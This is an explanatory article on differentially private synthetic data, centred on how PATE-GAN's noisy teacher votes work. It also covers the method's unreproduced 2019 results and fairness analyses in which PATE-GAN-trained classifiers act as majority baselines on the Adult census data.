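# Privacy and Fairness in Differentially Private Synthetic Data: The Case of PATE-GAN

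## Differential privacy and synthetic data

Synthetic data consists of artificial records that a program samples from a model of real ones. A hospital with 50,000 patient records can fit a model to them, draw 50,000 invented patients from the model and publish those instead. If the model is good, counts, averages and classifiers based on the invented patients will be nearly the same as those based on the real ones. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can influence what the program publishes. Enforcing this limit reduces accuracy, often more for small groups than for large ones. Researchers have measured this effect in some detail for PATE-GAN, a 2019 method that trains a neural network to produce artificial records under DP.

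### Why organisations publish artificial records

Organisations usually create synthetic data because access to the real data is restricted. University College London Hospitals (UCLH), a hospital trust, keeps patient data in a secure environment with audited access, and acknowledges in its policy paper on synthetic data that these controls hinder collaboration. Removing identifying details from real records is an older alternative to synthetic data, but it takes constant care. The trust gives the example of a COVID-19 file without names, birth dates or health-service numbers that still lists the number of rooms in each patient's home. Only one house in London has more than 700 rooms, so the file would reveal Queen Elizabeth II's COVID history.

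Statistics offices face the same problem with linked files. The US Census Bureau joins a household survey to tax and benefit records that it cannot release. According to its *Synthetic SIPP Data*, staff estimate the joint distribution of all the variables and replace the real values with random draws from it. The Bureau does not vouch for the synthetic file's accuracy, and it urges researchers not to publish anything from the file until staff have rerun the analysis on the confidential data, which they do for free. Health Data Insight's *Synthetic data demonstrates major benefits for cancer research* describes Simulacrum, a public synthetic version of England's cancer registry that researchers can use for preliminary analysis. The *Research Note* from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes how the regulator and its partners built a synthetic file from real retail banking data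 and added simulated money laundering so that firms can try out detection tools on it.

Some users could manage with published tables, but many do not want them. Hod and Canetti (2024), in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, describe first offering Israel's Ministry of Health a fixed list of statistics with noise added. The officials firmly refused and asked for a table with one row per birth. At first they also disliked synthetic data, because the public might take it for fake data from a government with something to hide. They accepted it after the researchers added a test of how closely each published row resembled a real one. In February 2024 the ministry published 165,915 six-field rows, one for each single birth in 2014.

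### How artificial records leak

Synthetic patient records can compromise real people's privacy even though the patients are invented. The model that generates them depends on the records it was trained on, and traces of a single record can survive into its output. The standard way to look for such traces is a membership inference attack, in which an attacker who already knows someone's details tries to work out whether that person's record was in the training data. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information, since a record in a cancer registry means a cancer diagnosis.

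Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, ran such attacks on three older generators and three public data sets. For each target record, they trained 1,000 copies of the generator on similar data, half with the target and half without it. They counted how many artificial records in each output matched the target on random subsets of its attributes, then trained a classifier on these counts to guess whether the target had been in the training data. Their score is the probability that the attack ranks an output made with the target above one made without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. For some unusual records the score passed 0.8. Nearly all of these outputs had passed the check common in industry, which tests only whether the artificial records lie at least as far from the training records as other real records do. When the team attacked every training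 record behind one generator's synthetic version of Adult, an extract from the 1994 US census, a fifth scored 0.6 or more.

Unusual records are the least protected, because removing the only person with some combination of attributes from the training data may noticeably change the model, whereas removing one of a thousand similar people barely changes it. In the experiments of *Synthetic Data -- Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2020), generators without a formal privacy guarantee protected randomly chosen records almost completely but left outliers exposed. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, conclude that synthetic data moves privacy risk towards rare records instead of removing it. They add that rare records often belong to members of minorities, who are also the hardest to model accurately.

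Testing a generator against more attacks would not settle whether it is private. Across 9 generators and 57 data sets, *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) found no attack that consistently beat the others, so a generator that withstands one attack may be vulnerable to another. Protection against every attack, including those not yet invented, has to come from the way the program works. Few products offer such protection. In an illustrative list of seven commercial tools, Zhao and colleagues marked only one as giving a quantified guarantee.

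### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same randomised program M. One run receives a data set D, and the other receives D′, which is D with one person's record added or removed. The program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

An output can be a number, a trained network or a whole synthetic data set. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so neither probability can be much larger than the other. An attacker who sees the output therefore learns little about whether any given person was in the data, regardless of what else the attacker knows or what method they use.

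The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. When δ is zero, ε caps the ratio between the two probabilities at about 1.05 for ε = 0.05, 2.7 for ε = 1, and 22,000 for ε = 10. This also limits what an attacker can conclude. If the attacker starts at even odds on whether Anna's record was in the data, then after seeing the output they can be at most 51% sure at ε = 0.05, 73% sure at ε = 1, and 99.995% sure at ε = 10.

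Israel released its birth data with ε = 9.98. Hod and Canetti acknowledge that this is high in theory, but they place it in the middle of the range of past releases and cite evidence that it protects against realistic attackers. This is possible because ε describes the worst case over all data sets, records and attacks, so a large value does not determine a person's actual risk. NIST, the US standards institute, has warned that a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well, and gives the example of a vendor that promises its software makes re-identification impossible.

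Privacy budgets from different papers are not always on the same scale. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) defines privacy by comparing data sets of equal size that differ in one record. Changing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a program with budget ε under the add-or-remove definition may have a budget of up to 2ε under this one.

The term δ (delta) allows a small exception to the cap, which private training of neural networks usually needs. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, 2022) uses δ = 10⁻⁵ to train PATE-GAN on data sets that include the 32,561 training records of Adult. A program that simply publishes each record in full with probability δ satisfies the definition with ε = 0. On Adult, with δ = 10⁻⁵, it would print at least one person's complete record in about 28% of runs. No sensible method works like this,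 but the definition alone does not exclude it, so δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. Zhao and colleagues point out that the permitted failures can fall mostly on rare and minority records, which are already the most exposed.

### What the noise does to a count

The Laplace mechanism is the simplest way to meet the definition with δ = 0. The curator, who holds the real data, computes the statistic's sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change it. The curator then adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The scale of the noise, which sets how widely it spreads, is the sensitivity divided by ε. At a distance x from the true answer, the probability density is proportional to e^(−x/scale). Adding or removing one record shifts the true answer by at most the sensitivity,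 so the density at any output changes by a factor of at most e^(sensitivity/scale), which equals e^ε.

One person can change a count by at most 1, so a count needs noise of scale 1/ε. The typical error, measured as the standard deviation, is √2 times the scale. Take a data set with one group of 50 people and another of 5,000:

| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the count | 1.4 | 14 |
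| As a share of the group of 50 | 2.8% | 28% |
| As a share of the group of 5,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% |

Every person in both groups gets the same privacy guarantee, but the relative error is a hundred times larger for the small group. The curator cannot fix this by adding less noise to small counts, because the amount of noise would then reveal the group's size.

If the 50 people are a random sample from a large population, their number varies by chance by about 7 from one sample to the next. The privacy noise is small compared with this variation at ε = 1 and twice as large at ε = 0.1. Statistics for small groups are therefore unreliable even without privacy protection, and a fair assessment has to separate sampling error from the error that privacy noise adds.

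### How budgets add up

A synthetic data set requires far more than one count. When a program computes several statistics about the same people, the privacy budgets add up, so two steps with budgets ε₁ and ε₂ have a total budget of ε₁ + ε₂. This rule is called composition. Counts of groups that do not overlap can each use the full budget, because each person affects only one count. But a generator has to reproduce the distributions of age, income and diagnosis and the relations between them, and each person affects all of these, so the budgets add up.

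If 100 overlapping counts share a total budget of 1, each gets ε = 0.01 and has a typical error of 141, nearly three times the size of the group of 50. The noisy count for that group is zero or below about 30% of the time. A data set can't hold a negative number of people, so a program that builds records from such counts has to replace the negative ones with zero. Over many runs, this would raise the group's average count from 50 to about 80. The same procedure has little effect on a count of 5,000, whose typical error is under 3%.

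A positive δ allows a smaller bound on the total ε of a computation with many steps. For 100 steps at ε = 0.05 each, plain addition gives a total of 5. A more refined theorem gives about 2.7 with an extra δ of 10⁻⁵, because the privacy losses of the separate steps rarely all have the same sign. PATE-GAN uses this more refined kind of accounting.

Differential privacy also limits what an output can reveal about a group. When δ is zero, removing k people changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(kε). For 20 people at ε = 0.05, that factor is about 2.7. An output that is likely with the group in the data is therefore still fairly likely without it, so an analyst cannot reliably tell whether the group was included. This protection does not extend to groups much larger than 1/ε.

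Differential privacy also suits synthetic data because of its post-processing property. Once a program has produced a private output, nothing anyone does with that output alone can weaken the guarantee. A curator who has trained a private model can draw a million records from it, and the recipients can copy them, combine them with other files or train classifiers on them, without using more of the privacy budget. Israel's health ministry required that no published row be unique, and Hod and Canetti met this requirement by altering the synthetic table after they had generated it, with no loss of privacy. For the same reason, Angelozzi and Arcolezi could apply fairness corrections to private synthetic data without weakening the guarantee.

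The post-processing property covers only steps that don't use the real data. Hod and Canetti stress that choosing between models, tuning their settings and checking the result against the original records all use private data, so each needs its own share of the privacy budget. Post-processing also does not restore lost accuracy. If the noise has wiped out a small group, no later step can recover it from the output alone.

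### Generative adversarial networks

PATE-GAN builds on the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers z into an artificial record g(z). The discriminator gives each record x, real or artificial, a probability p(x) that it is real. The two networks train in alternation. The discriminator adjusts its weights to raise the average of log p(x) over real records plus the average of log(1 − p(g(z))) over artificial ones, which makes it better at telling them apart. The generator then adjusts its weights to lower the same quantity, which makes its records harder to distinguish from real ones. The generator never receives a real record and learns about the data only through the discriminator. If the discriminator's training is differentially private, the privacy guarantee therefore extends, by post-processing,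 to the generator and every record it produces. PATE-GAN makes this training private by using noisy votes from many discriminators, each trained on a separate part of the data.

### Who pays for the protection

The privacy parameter ε sets how much protection each person receives, but it does not determine how the loss of accuracy is distributed among groups in the data, which varies by generator. Ganev and colleagues found that PATE-GAN mostly made large classes even larger, while PrivBayes, which works from noisy counts, evened out class sizes. With both, classifiers trained on the synthetic data tended to lose more accuracy on small classes and groups, or to vary more from run to run. A patient with a rare disease may therefore get the least use out of the protected data, despite standing to lose the most from a leak. For PATE-GAN, as for any private generator, the questions are which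 groups lose accuracy and how much of that loss the noise causes.

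## How PATE-GAN learns from noisy votes

If many models trained on different people's records all give the same answer, that answer cannot depend much on any one person's records. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) uses this observation in Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), a method for training classifiers. PATE-GAN adapts PATE to train a generator.

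### Teachers, votes and a student

In PATE, the curator splits the private records into subsets, with each person's record in exactly one, and trains a model called a teacher on each subset. Each teacher votes on the class of a new input. The curator adds Laplace noise to each class's vote count and releases only the class with the highest noisy count. One person's record can affect only one teacher, and so only one vote on each input. The privacy guarantee covers the worst case, in which changing one record could change any of that teacher's votes, so it holds for any type of teacher model.

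The curator has the teachers label a fixed number of public, unlabelled inputs, trains another model, the student, on the labelled inputs, and releases only the student. The curator cannot publish the teachers because their weights may retain traces of their training records, and cannot let the public query them because every answer uses some of the privacy budget. By the post-processing property, anyone can query the student without limit.

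On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, Papernot, Abadi and colleagues used 250 teachers with 240 images each. Individual teachers classified 84% of test images correctly on average, while the noisy vote was correct for 93%. A student trained with 100 noisy labels and several thousand unlabelled images reached 98.0% accuracy at ε = 2.04, compared with 99.2% for a model trained without privacy. On hospital records, the student predicted whether diabetic patients would soon be readmitted with about 94% accuracy at ε = 1.44, matching the non-private model. These results depend on the team treating part of each test set as public data, which gave the student the same kind of inputs as the private data. Hospitals rarely have public patient records.

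The method is weakest where the teachers disagree. Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, note that a split vote is more likely to give a wrong label and also uses more of the privacy budget. They therefore had the curator add noise to the top count and leave the question unanswered if the result fell below a threshold. On a task with 150 types of printed character and 5,000 teachers, this left about a tenth of 12,000 questions unanswered. The student scored 75.5% at ε = 2.03, compared with 72.4% at ε = 4.3 under the 2016 rule. The team also switched from Laplace to Gaussian noise, but *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) found that the two give nearly the same accuracy for the same privacy, so the gain may have come mostly from skipping split votes. The experiment provides little evidence about rare classes because the team had removed those with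 very few images, most of which were mislabelled.

PATE-GAN follows the 2016 rule. It adds Laplace noise and labels every record, however close the vote.

### The training loop

Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar (2019), in *PATE-GAN*, replaced the single discriminator of a GAN with PATE's teachers and student. Each teacher now answers only one question, which is whether a given record is real or generated. The curator chooses the budget ε, the allowance δ, the number of teachers k and the noise parameter λ. Training then runs as follows, with the batch sizes and repetitions of the 2019 paper:

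1. The program splits the N real records into k slices of N/k records each.
2. The generator turns 64 lists of random numbers into 64 artificial records. Each teacher compares them with 64 real records from its own slice, and adjusts its weights to give the real ones a higher probability of being real and the artificial ones a lower probability. The program does this five times.
3. The generator makes a fresh batch of 64 records. Every teacher votes "real" or "fake" on each one. The program adds Laplace noise of scale 1/λ to both counts and labels the record according to the larger noisy count.
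4. The student, which is also a discriminator, adjusts its weights to fit these noisy labels. Steps 3 and 4 run five times.
5. The generator makes another batch and adjusts its weights so that the student gives its records a higher probability of being real.
6. The program calculates how much of the budget it has spent. If some is left, it returns to step 2. Otherwise it stops and outputs the generator.

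Each pass through the loop therefore uses 320 noisy labels to update the generator once. The loop uses real records only in step 2, to train the teachers. The student and the generator get information about those records only through the teachers' noisy labels. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, the noise added in step 3 also protects everything computed from those labels.

The generator learns from the student rather than directly from the teachers because it needs a gradient, which indicates how a discriminator's score would change if each value in the record changed slightly. A yes-or-no vote has no gradient, and the teachers' own gradients would reveal information about their slices of the data. The student gives the generator a smooth score that it can use as often as necessary without further privacy loss.

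Later designs keep the same loop but change its parts. For example, *PATE-TabTransGAN* (Youssef and Woźniak, 2026) uses Gaussian noise, retrains its teachers from scratch in every round, and uses a Transformer as the student because Transformers are better at modelling relations between columns.

### How often the noise changes a label

Suppose there are 100 teachers and λ = 0.1. The noise on each count then has a scale of 10, so the typical error is about 14 votes. The generator produces a patient record that lists a seven-year-old as widowed, and 90 teachers vote "fake" and 10 vote "real". It also produces a more plausible record, which gets 55 "real" votes and 45 "fake" votes.

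Write n0 for the number of "fake" votes and n1 for the number of "real" votes. The noise overturns the majority when it favours the losing side by more than the margin |n0 − n1|. Each count receives its own independent Laplace noise, so what matters is the difference between the two draws. Measured in units of 1/λ, that difference has the density (1 + |x|) / (4 exp(|x|)). The area under this curve beyond λ|n0 − n1| is the probability of a wrong label:

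q = (2 + λ|n0 − n1|) / (4 exp(λ|n0 − n1|))

For the child widow, λ|n0 − n1| is 8 and q is 10/(4e⁸), or about 0.08%. For the plausible record, λ|n0 − n1| is 1 and q is 3/(4e), or about 28%. The formula is exact for two classes. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues derived it as an upper bound for any number of classes, and Jordon and colleagues use it to calculate the budget. Jordon and colleagues' notation is inconsistent, since one passage treats λ as the scale of the noise, while the budget formulas treat the scale as 1/λ.

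| Vote among 100 teachers | Overturned at λ = 0.1 | Overturned at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 28% | 38% |
| 60 to 40 | 14% | 28% |
| 70 to 30 | 2.7% | 14% |
| 90 to 10 | 0.08% | 2.7% |

The labels are therefore reliable when artificial records are obviously wrong, but unreliable when the differences are subtle. This is a bigger problem for a GAN than for a classifier. PATE's original teachers tend to agree more as they get better at recognising digits, whereas a GAN succeeds when its discriminators can no longer tell artificial records from real ones. As the generator improves, the votes get closer and the noise decides a larger share of the labels. Close votes also use more of the privacy budget, and PATE-GAN has no threshold for skipping them.

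The student can average out some of these errors. If the generator makes many similar records and the teachers split 55 to 45 in favour of "real" on each, about 72% of the records will be labelled "real", and the student can learn that such records are more likely real than not. If a batch contains only one record of an unusual kind, the student gets a single noisy label for that kind and cannot average out the error within the batch.

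### Training without public data

PATE's student learns from public inputs, while PATE-GAN's learns from records that its generator can make in any quantity from random numbers. The curator therefore needs no public data, so the method can be used for data such as medical records, where public examples are scarce.

PATE-GAN assumes that some of the generated records already look realistic to the teachers. Suppose that an untrained generator pairs every diagnosis with the wrong drugs. All 100 teachers vote "fake", and the noise almost never overturns a unanimous vote, so the student receives almost only "fake" labels. It can fit them by giving every record a low score. Because it has never seen a correct pairing, its gradient cannot guide the generator towards one. The discriminator in an ordinary GAN avoids this problem because it trains on real records, which contain correct pairings.

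Long, Wang and colleagues, in *G-PATE*, call this PATE-GAN's key limitation. They argue that if the teachers label most generated records as fake, the student trains on a biased sample and fails to learn the true distribution. An earlier version of their paper, *Scalable Differentially Private Generative Student Model via PATE* (Long, Lin and colleagues, 2019), adds that training may not help. In theory, a generator could produce every possible record, including the real ones, but only before it converges, so the student may never see some kinds of real record.

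This should matter more as the number of columns grows. A random generator will produce some plausible rows of a ten-column table by chance, but it will practically never produce a plausible photograph. Consistent with this, *privGAN* (2020) reports that its experiments with PATE-GAN produced no recognisable image and that no successful attempt was known. The experiments used only five teachers, and noise can easily overturn the votes of so small a group. However, they covered values of λ from 0.01 to 50, which include settings with almost no noise, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the failure.

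G-PATE, the alternative proposed by Long, Wang and colleagues, has no student. Each teacher computes how a generated record would have to change to look more real, and the teachers vote on the direction of the change. The program sorts each teacher's proposed change into a few intervals, picks the interval with the most votes after adding noise, and passes the result to the generator. The generator can therefore learn even from a record that every teacher classifies as fake. This method requires a separate vote for every dimension of the record, so the program first compresses each proposed change to a few numbers.

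### How many teachers to use

Adding teachers makes the noisy vote more reliable but each teacher less accurate. With more teachers, a given percentage majority corresponds to a larger margin in votes. A split of 55% to 45% is a margin of 10 votes among 100 teachers and 100 votes among 1,000. At λ = 0.1, the noise overturns the first about 28% of the time and the second about 0.01%. But with ten times as many teachers, each trains on a tenth as many records and becomes less accurate. In the 2016 experiments on MNIST, the margin between the top two digits stayed above 60% of the teachers even with 250 of them, so using more teachers helped. Long, Lin and colleagues found that raising the number of teachers from 2,000 to 4,000 improved the accuracy of classifiers trained on G-PATE's images from 42% to 56% at ε = 1, even though it left only 15 MNIST images for each teacher.

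Jordon and colleagues tried a range of teacher counts for PATE-GAN and got the best results with N/1,000, or one teacher for every 1,000 training records. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) reports that using N/5,000 teachers instead made a negligible difference on Jordon and colleagues' main data set. Ganev and colleagues repeated the comparison with other programs on brain recordings. Two programs improved as each teacher's share of the data grew from 50 to 1,000 records and got worse beyond that, while two others showed no clear pattern.

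The number of teachers under the rule also varies widely with the size of the data. The rule gives between 200 and 300 teachers for the 284,807 card transactions, but about ten for the 11,500 brain recordings. A unanimous vote of ten teachers has a margin of ten, the same as a 55 to 45 vote among a hundred, so at λ = 0.1 the noise would overturn it 28% of the time. A curator with a small data set has to raise λ, which weakens the protection of each vote, or accept labels that are often wrong. The rule cannot apply as stated to a file with fewer than 1,000 records, because it gives less than one teacher.

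### The results of 2019

Jordon and colleagues tested PATE-GAN on six data sets, two of which are not public. They trained 12 types of classifier on synthetic data generated at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, then tested each on real records. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a fraud, above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. They compared PATE-GAN with DPGAN, an earlier private GAN that adds noise to its discriminator's gradients. The table gives their averages over the 12 classifiers for the four public data sets.

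| Data set | Records | Share of rarer class | PATE-GAN | DPGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 284,807 | 0.17% | 0.8737 | 0.8578 |
| Cervical cancer | 858 | 6.4% | 0.9108 | 0.8699 |
| Spoken letters | 7,797 | 19% | 0.6399 | 0.5577 |
| Brain recordings | 11,500 | 20% | 0.7681 | 0.6718 |

PATE-GAN scored higher on every dataset. Its lead on card fraud is small, even compared with the gap between it and classifiers trained on the real transactions, which averaged 0.9438. Jordon and colleagues also tested an ordinary GAN without privacy protection. It averaged 0.903 over the four classifiers whose scores Long, Lin and colleagues reprint, while PATE-GAN averaged 0.887. By these figures, most of the drop in score came from replacing real transactions with GAN-generated ones, and a smaller part came from the privacy protection.

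The paper also proposed testing whether synthetic data ranks algorithms in the same order as real data does, because researchers may want to use synthetic data to compare algorithms. Jordon and colleagues reported that PATE-GAN beat the previous best method on this test as well.

These numbers are best treated as a record of what was reported in 2019. Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro could not reproduce them with any of six public implementations. Youssef and Woźniak reprint scores from another study in which PATE-GAN did no better than guessing, with 0.50 on Adult at ε = 3 and 0.49 on the cervical cancer data at ε = 2. Comparisons that copy the 2019 scores have the same problem. For example, Long, Lin and colleagues report 0.907 for G-PATE on card fraud against the published 0.887 for PATE-GAN. Their private generator also beat the published score of the GAN without privacy, which suggests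 that differences in set-up explain at least part of the gap.

The 2019 tests were also poorly suited to showing what happens to small groups. Long, Lin and colleagues note that PATE-GAN treated the ratio between the classes as public information, whereas they used ε = 0.01 to estimate it privately. Because the real ratio was supplied, the synthetic data contained the right share of frauds however badly the generator had learned them, so the experiment could not detect distorted class sizes. The original code scores 0.876 on card fraud when it receives the class shares and exactly 0.5 when it does not. The 2019 paper also averaged its scores over whole test sets and reported no results by group. A classifier that worked well for most patients and failed for a minority could have earned the same AUROC as one that worked equally well for everyone.

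## What counts as unequal treatment in synthetic data

Researchers use "unfairness" in synthetic data to refer to three problems. The data may contain too many or too few records from a group, it may distort how the group relates to an outcome such as income, or a downstream classifier (one trained on the synthetic data and tested on real data) may work worse for that group. Each problem can occur without the others.

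### Sizes, links and predictions

The Adult census data can illustrate all three. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) counts 32,650 men and 16,192 women in it. According to *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (2023), 30% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000 a year, which is about 24% of everyone in the data.

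Size distortion is the difference between a group's share of the synthetic data and its share of the real data. Women make up 33% of the Adult dataset, so a synthetic version with 20% women would have a size distortion of −13 percentage points. The same measure works for classes, such as high earners.

Synthetic data can misrepresent the relationship between two attributes even when each group's share is correct. Suppose a synthetic file has the correct shares of women (33%) and high earners (24%), but high earners make up 24% of both women and men. An economist using this file would wrongly conclude that women earn more than $50,000 as often as men do. A generator can also exaggerate a real relationship or create one that the real data does not contain.

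A synthetic file can have the right group sizes and the right link between sex and income, yet a classifier trained on it can still work less well for women. If the generator gives high-earning women random occupations but keeps realistic ones for men, the classifier can learn to recognise high-earning men by their jobs, but not high-earning women.

### Three measures for a classifier

Computer scientists have proposed more than 20 measures of fairness, by Le Quy and colleagues' count. Angelozzi and Arcolezi use three common ones. Let Y be a person's true answer, with 1 for "yes" (here, an income above $50,000) and 0 for "no", and let Ŷ be the classifier's prediction. For men and women, the measures are:

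accuracy gap = Pr[Ŷ = Y | man] − Pr[Ŷ = Y | woman]

statistical parity difference = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | man] − Pr[Ŷ = 1 | woman]

equal opportunity difference = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, man] − Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, woman]

The accuracy gap compares how often the predictions are right for each group. The statistical parity difference compares how often each group gets a "yes", whether or not it is correct. The equal opportunity difference compares true positive rates, here the share of high earners in each group that the classifier identifies. For each metric, zero means equal treatment.

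The three measures can favour different groups for the same classifier. Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of differentially private synthetic data for utility and fairness*, trained a logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, on real Adult records. It classified 92.4% of women and 80.4% of men correctly, an accuracy gap of −0.120 in favour of women. But it predicted a high income for 24.4% of men and only 5.5% of women, a parity difference of 0.189 in favour of men. The equal opportunity difference also favoured men, at 0.173. The published figures imply that the classifier correctly identified about 58% of the high-earning men and 40% of the high-earning women.

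The high accuracy for women comes mostly from the choice of threshold. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the data to a 1994 US government survey and found that $50,000 was the 89th percentile of women's incomes. A classifier that always predicts "no" would therefore be right for almost nine women in ten. Ding and colleagues call the higher accuracy for women atypical, since models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups. When they rebuilt the data with thresholds from $6,000 to $70,000, both accuracy and the size of the fairness violations changed substantially. A fairness result on Adult may therefore not hold on other data.

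Le Quy and colleagues note that statistical parity ignores the true answers, which makes it a poor fit for many tasks. A stricter criterion, equalised odds, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates (the shares of low earners whom the classifier wrongly labels as high earners). Pereira and colleagues use the names "equal opportunity" and "equality of odds" interchangeably, but their formula covers only true positive rates.

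### Comparing what each group loses

The logistic regression above had all three gaps before any synthetic data was involved. To find out what the synthetic data adds, one has to compare each group with itself. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, build this comparison into their definition. Write u(synthetic, k) for how useful the synthetic data is for group k, as measured on real test records from that group, and u(real, k) for the same measure when the analyst uses the real training data instead. A generator has no disparate impact if, for every pair of groups k and j,

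| [u(synthetic, k) − u(real, k)] − [u(synthetic, j) − u(real, j)] | ≤ τ

Each square bracket is one group's change in usefulness, which is normally a loss. The difference between the brackets is the excess loss, and τ is the largest excess loss the analyst will accept.

AIM is a generator that fits a model to noisy counts. In Pereira and colleagues' experiment at ε = 5, replacing the real Adult records with AIM's synthetic records reduced the classifier's accuracy from 92.4% to 91.9% for women and from 80.4% to 79.4% for men. The excess loss for men was therefore 0.5 points. AIM passes with τ set at one point, even though the classifier is still 12.5 points more accurate for women. Andrey and colleagues warn that their definition does not imply equal accuracy across groups. They advise analysts who want equal accuracy or statistical parity to choose a training algorithm that enforces it.

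Most earlier work on fairness in synthetic data treats the real data as biased and designs the generator to remove the bias. *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*, for example, aims to produce data from which a classifier learns to give men and women a "yes" equally often. Andrey and colleagues instead assume that the real data is sound and ask whether the generator copies it equally well for everyone. A perfect copy of Adult, in which 30% of men and 11% of women are high earners, meets their definition exactly but fails the parity goal. The right aim depends on the use. A labour economist needs the data to preserve the gap between men's and women's incomes, whereas a lender building a screening model may want to remove it.

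The term "disparate impact" can be confusing because it has an older legal meaning. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, define it as the rate of favourable outcomes in the disadvantaged group divided by the rate in the other group. They trace the common minimum of 0.8, the four-fifths rule, to a California employment commission in 1971. In the real Adult data the ratio is 0.109/0.303, or 0.36, far below that minimum. Andrey and colleagues' measure doesn't use this ratio, so this imbalance would not worsen a generator's score.

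Their definition also leaves the analyst to choose what "useful" means, and that choice can change the conclusion. In their tests, the ranking of groups by how much they lost out changed with the measure. For example, they note that if the generator badly models an attribute unrelated to the one a classifier predicts, the classifier may perform almost as well, but a person reading the records may find them unrealistic or even prejudiced.

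### When a useless classifier looks fair

Pereira and colleagues compared eight private generators. Four work from noisy counts (AIM, MST, MWEM PGM and PrivBayes), and four are GANs (DP-GAN, DP-CTGAN, PATE-GAN and PATE-CTGAN). DP-CTGAN and PATE-CTGAN build on CTGAN, a GAN designed for tables that mix categories and numbers. DP-CTGAN adds noise to the gradients, while PATE-CTGAN uses PATE-GAN's voting scheme.

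The researchers used 32,561 records from Adult and 7,214 from COMPAS, which records whether US defendants reoffended. They also made a version of COMPAS with some labels changed to remove discrimination. They split each data set at random ten times, ran every generator on 80% of the records at ε = 0.5, 1, 5 and 10, and trained a logistic regression on each synthetic file. They tested each classifier on the remaining 20% of the real records, and separately on synthetic records, to learn whether someone without access to the real data could judge it correctly.

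The table gives their average results on real test records from Adult at ε = 5. The last column is the AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Training data | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | Parity difference | Equal opportunity difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.924 | 0.804 | 0.189 | 0.173 | 0.892 |
| AIM | 0.919 | 0.794 | 0.193 | 0.209 | 0.886 |
| MWEM PGM | 0.909 | 0.779 | 0.168 | 0.206 | 0.850 |
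| MST | 0.914 | 0.756 | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.836 |
| PrivBayes | 0.892 | 0.709 | 0.051 | 0.094 | 0.846 |
| DP-GAN | 0.733 | 0.585 | 0.346 | 0.527 | 0.667 |
| DP-CTGAN | 0.889 | 0.693 | −0.001 | −0.002 | 0.284 |
| PATE-GAN | 0.892 | 0.695 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.210 |
| PATE-CTGAN | 0.892 | 0.695 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.343 |

Pereira and colleagues found that classifiers trained on data from PATE-GAN and PATE-CTGAN almost never predicted "yes". These classifiers therefore scored as perfectly fair on parity and equal opportunity, better than the classifier trained on real records, and their accuracy for women was also respectable. The paper concludes that a model trained on such data "acts like a majority baseline classifier for all groups", meaning that it gives everybody the most common answer. The 2023 preprint discusses this effect only for PATE-CTGAN, and the journal version extends the discussion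 to PATE-GAN.

The subgroup accuracies confirm this. They match the share of low earners in each group and do not reflect anything the classifier learned from the synthetic data. In the real data, 10.9% of women and 30.3% of men are high earners, so a classifier that always predicts "no" should be right about 89.1% of women and 69.7% of men. Classifiers trained on data from the two PATE generators were right about 89.2% of women and 69.5% of men. Differences this small are expected because the test records are random samples. *FairTest* (2015), an independent analysis, also found that 89% of women and 70% of men are low earners.

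Consider 1,000 women and 1,000 men from Adult, of whom 109 women and 303 men are high earners, and a classifier that always predicts "no":

| | Women | Men | Difference (men − women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 891 of 1,000 | 697 of 1,000 | −0.194 |
| "Yes" predictions | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 |
| High earners found | 0 of 109 | 0 of 303 | 0 |
| Low earners wrongly labelled "yes" | 0 of 891 | 0 of 697 | 0 |

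A classifier that predicts an income of $50,000 or less for everyone satisfies statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds exactly. It is also useless, since a lender that relied on it would turn down every applicant. It would still be right about 76% of the time on the full Adult dataset, because *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) reports that about 76% of people in the dataset have incomes in that range.

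The PATE-GAN classifier had an AUROC of 0.210, worse than the 0.5 that a constant score would get. It gave a random high earner a lower score than a random low earner 79% of the time. It predicted that no one was a high earner only because no one's estimated probability reached the usual cut-off of one half. A user who lowered the cut-off to pick out some high earners would mostly have picked low earners.

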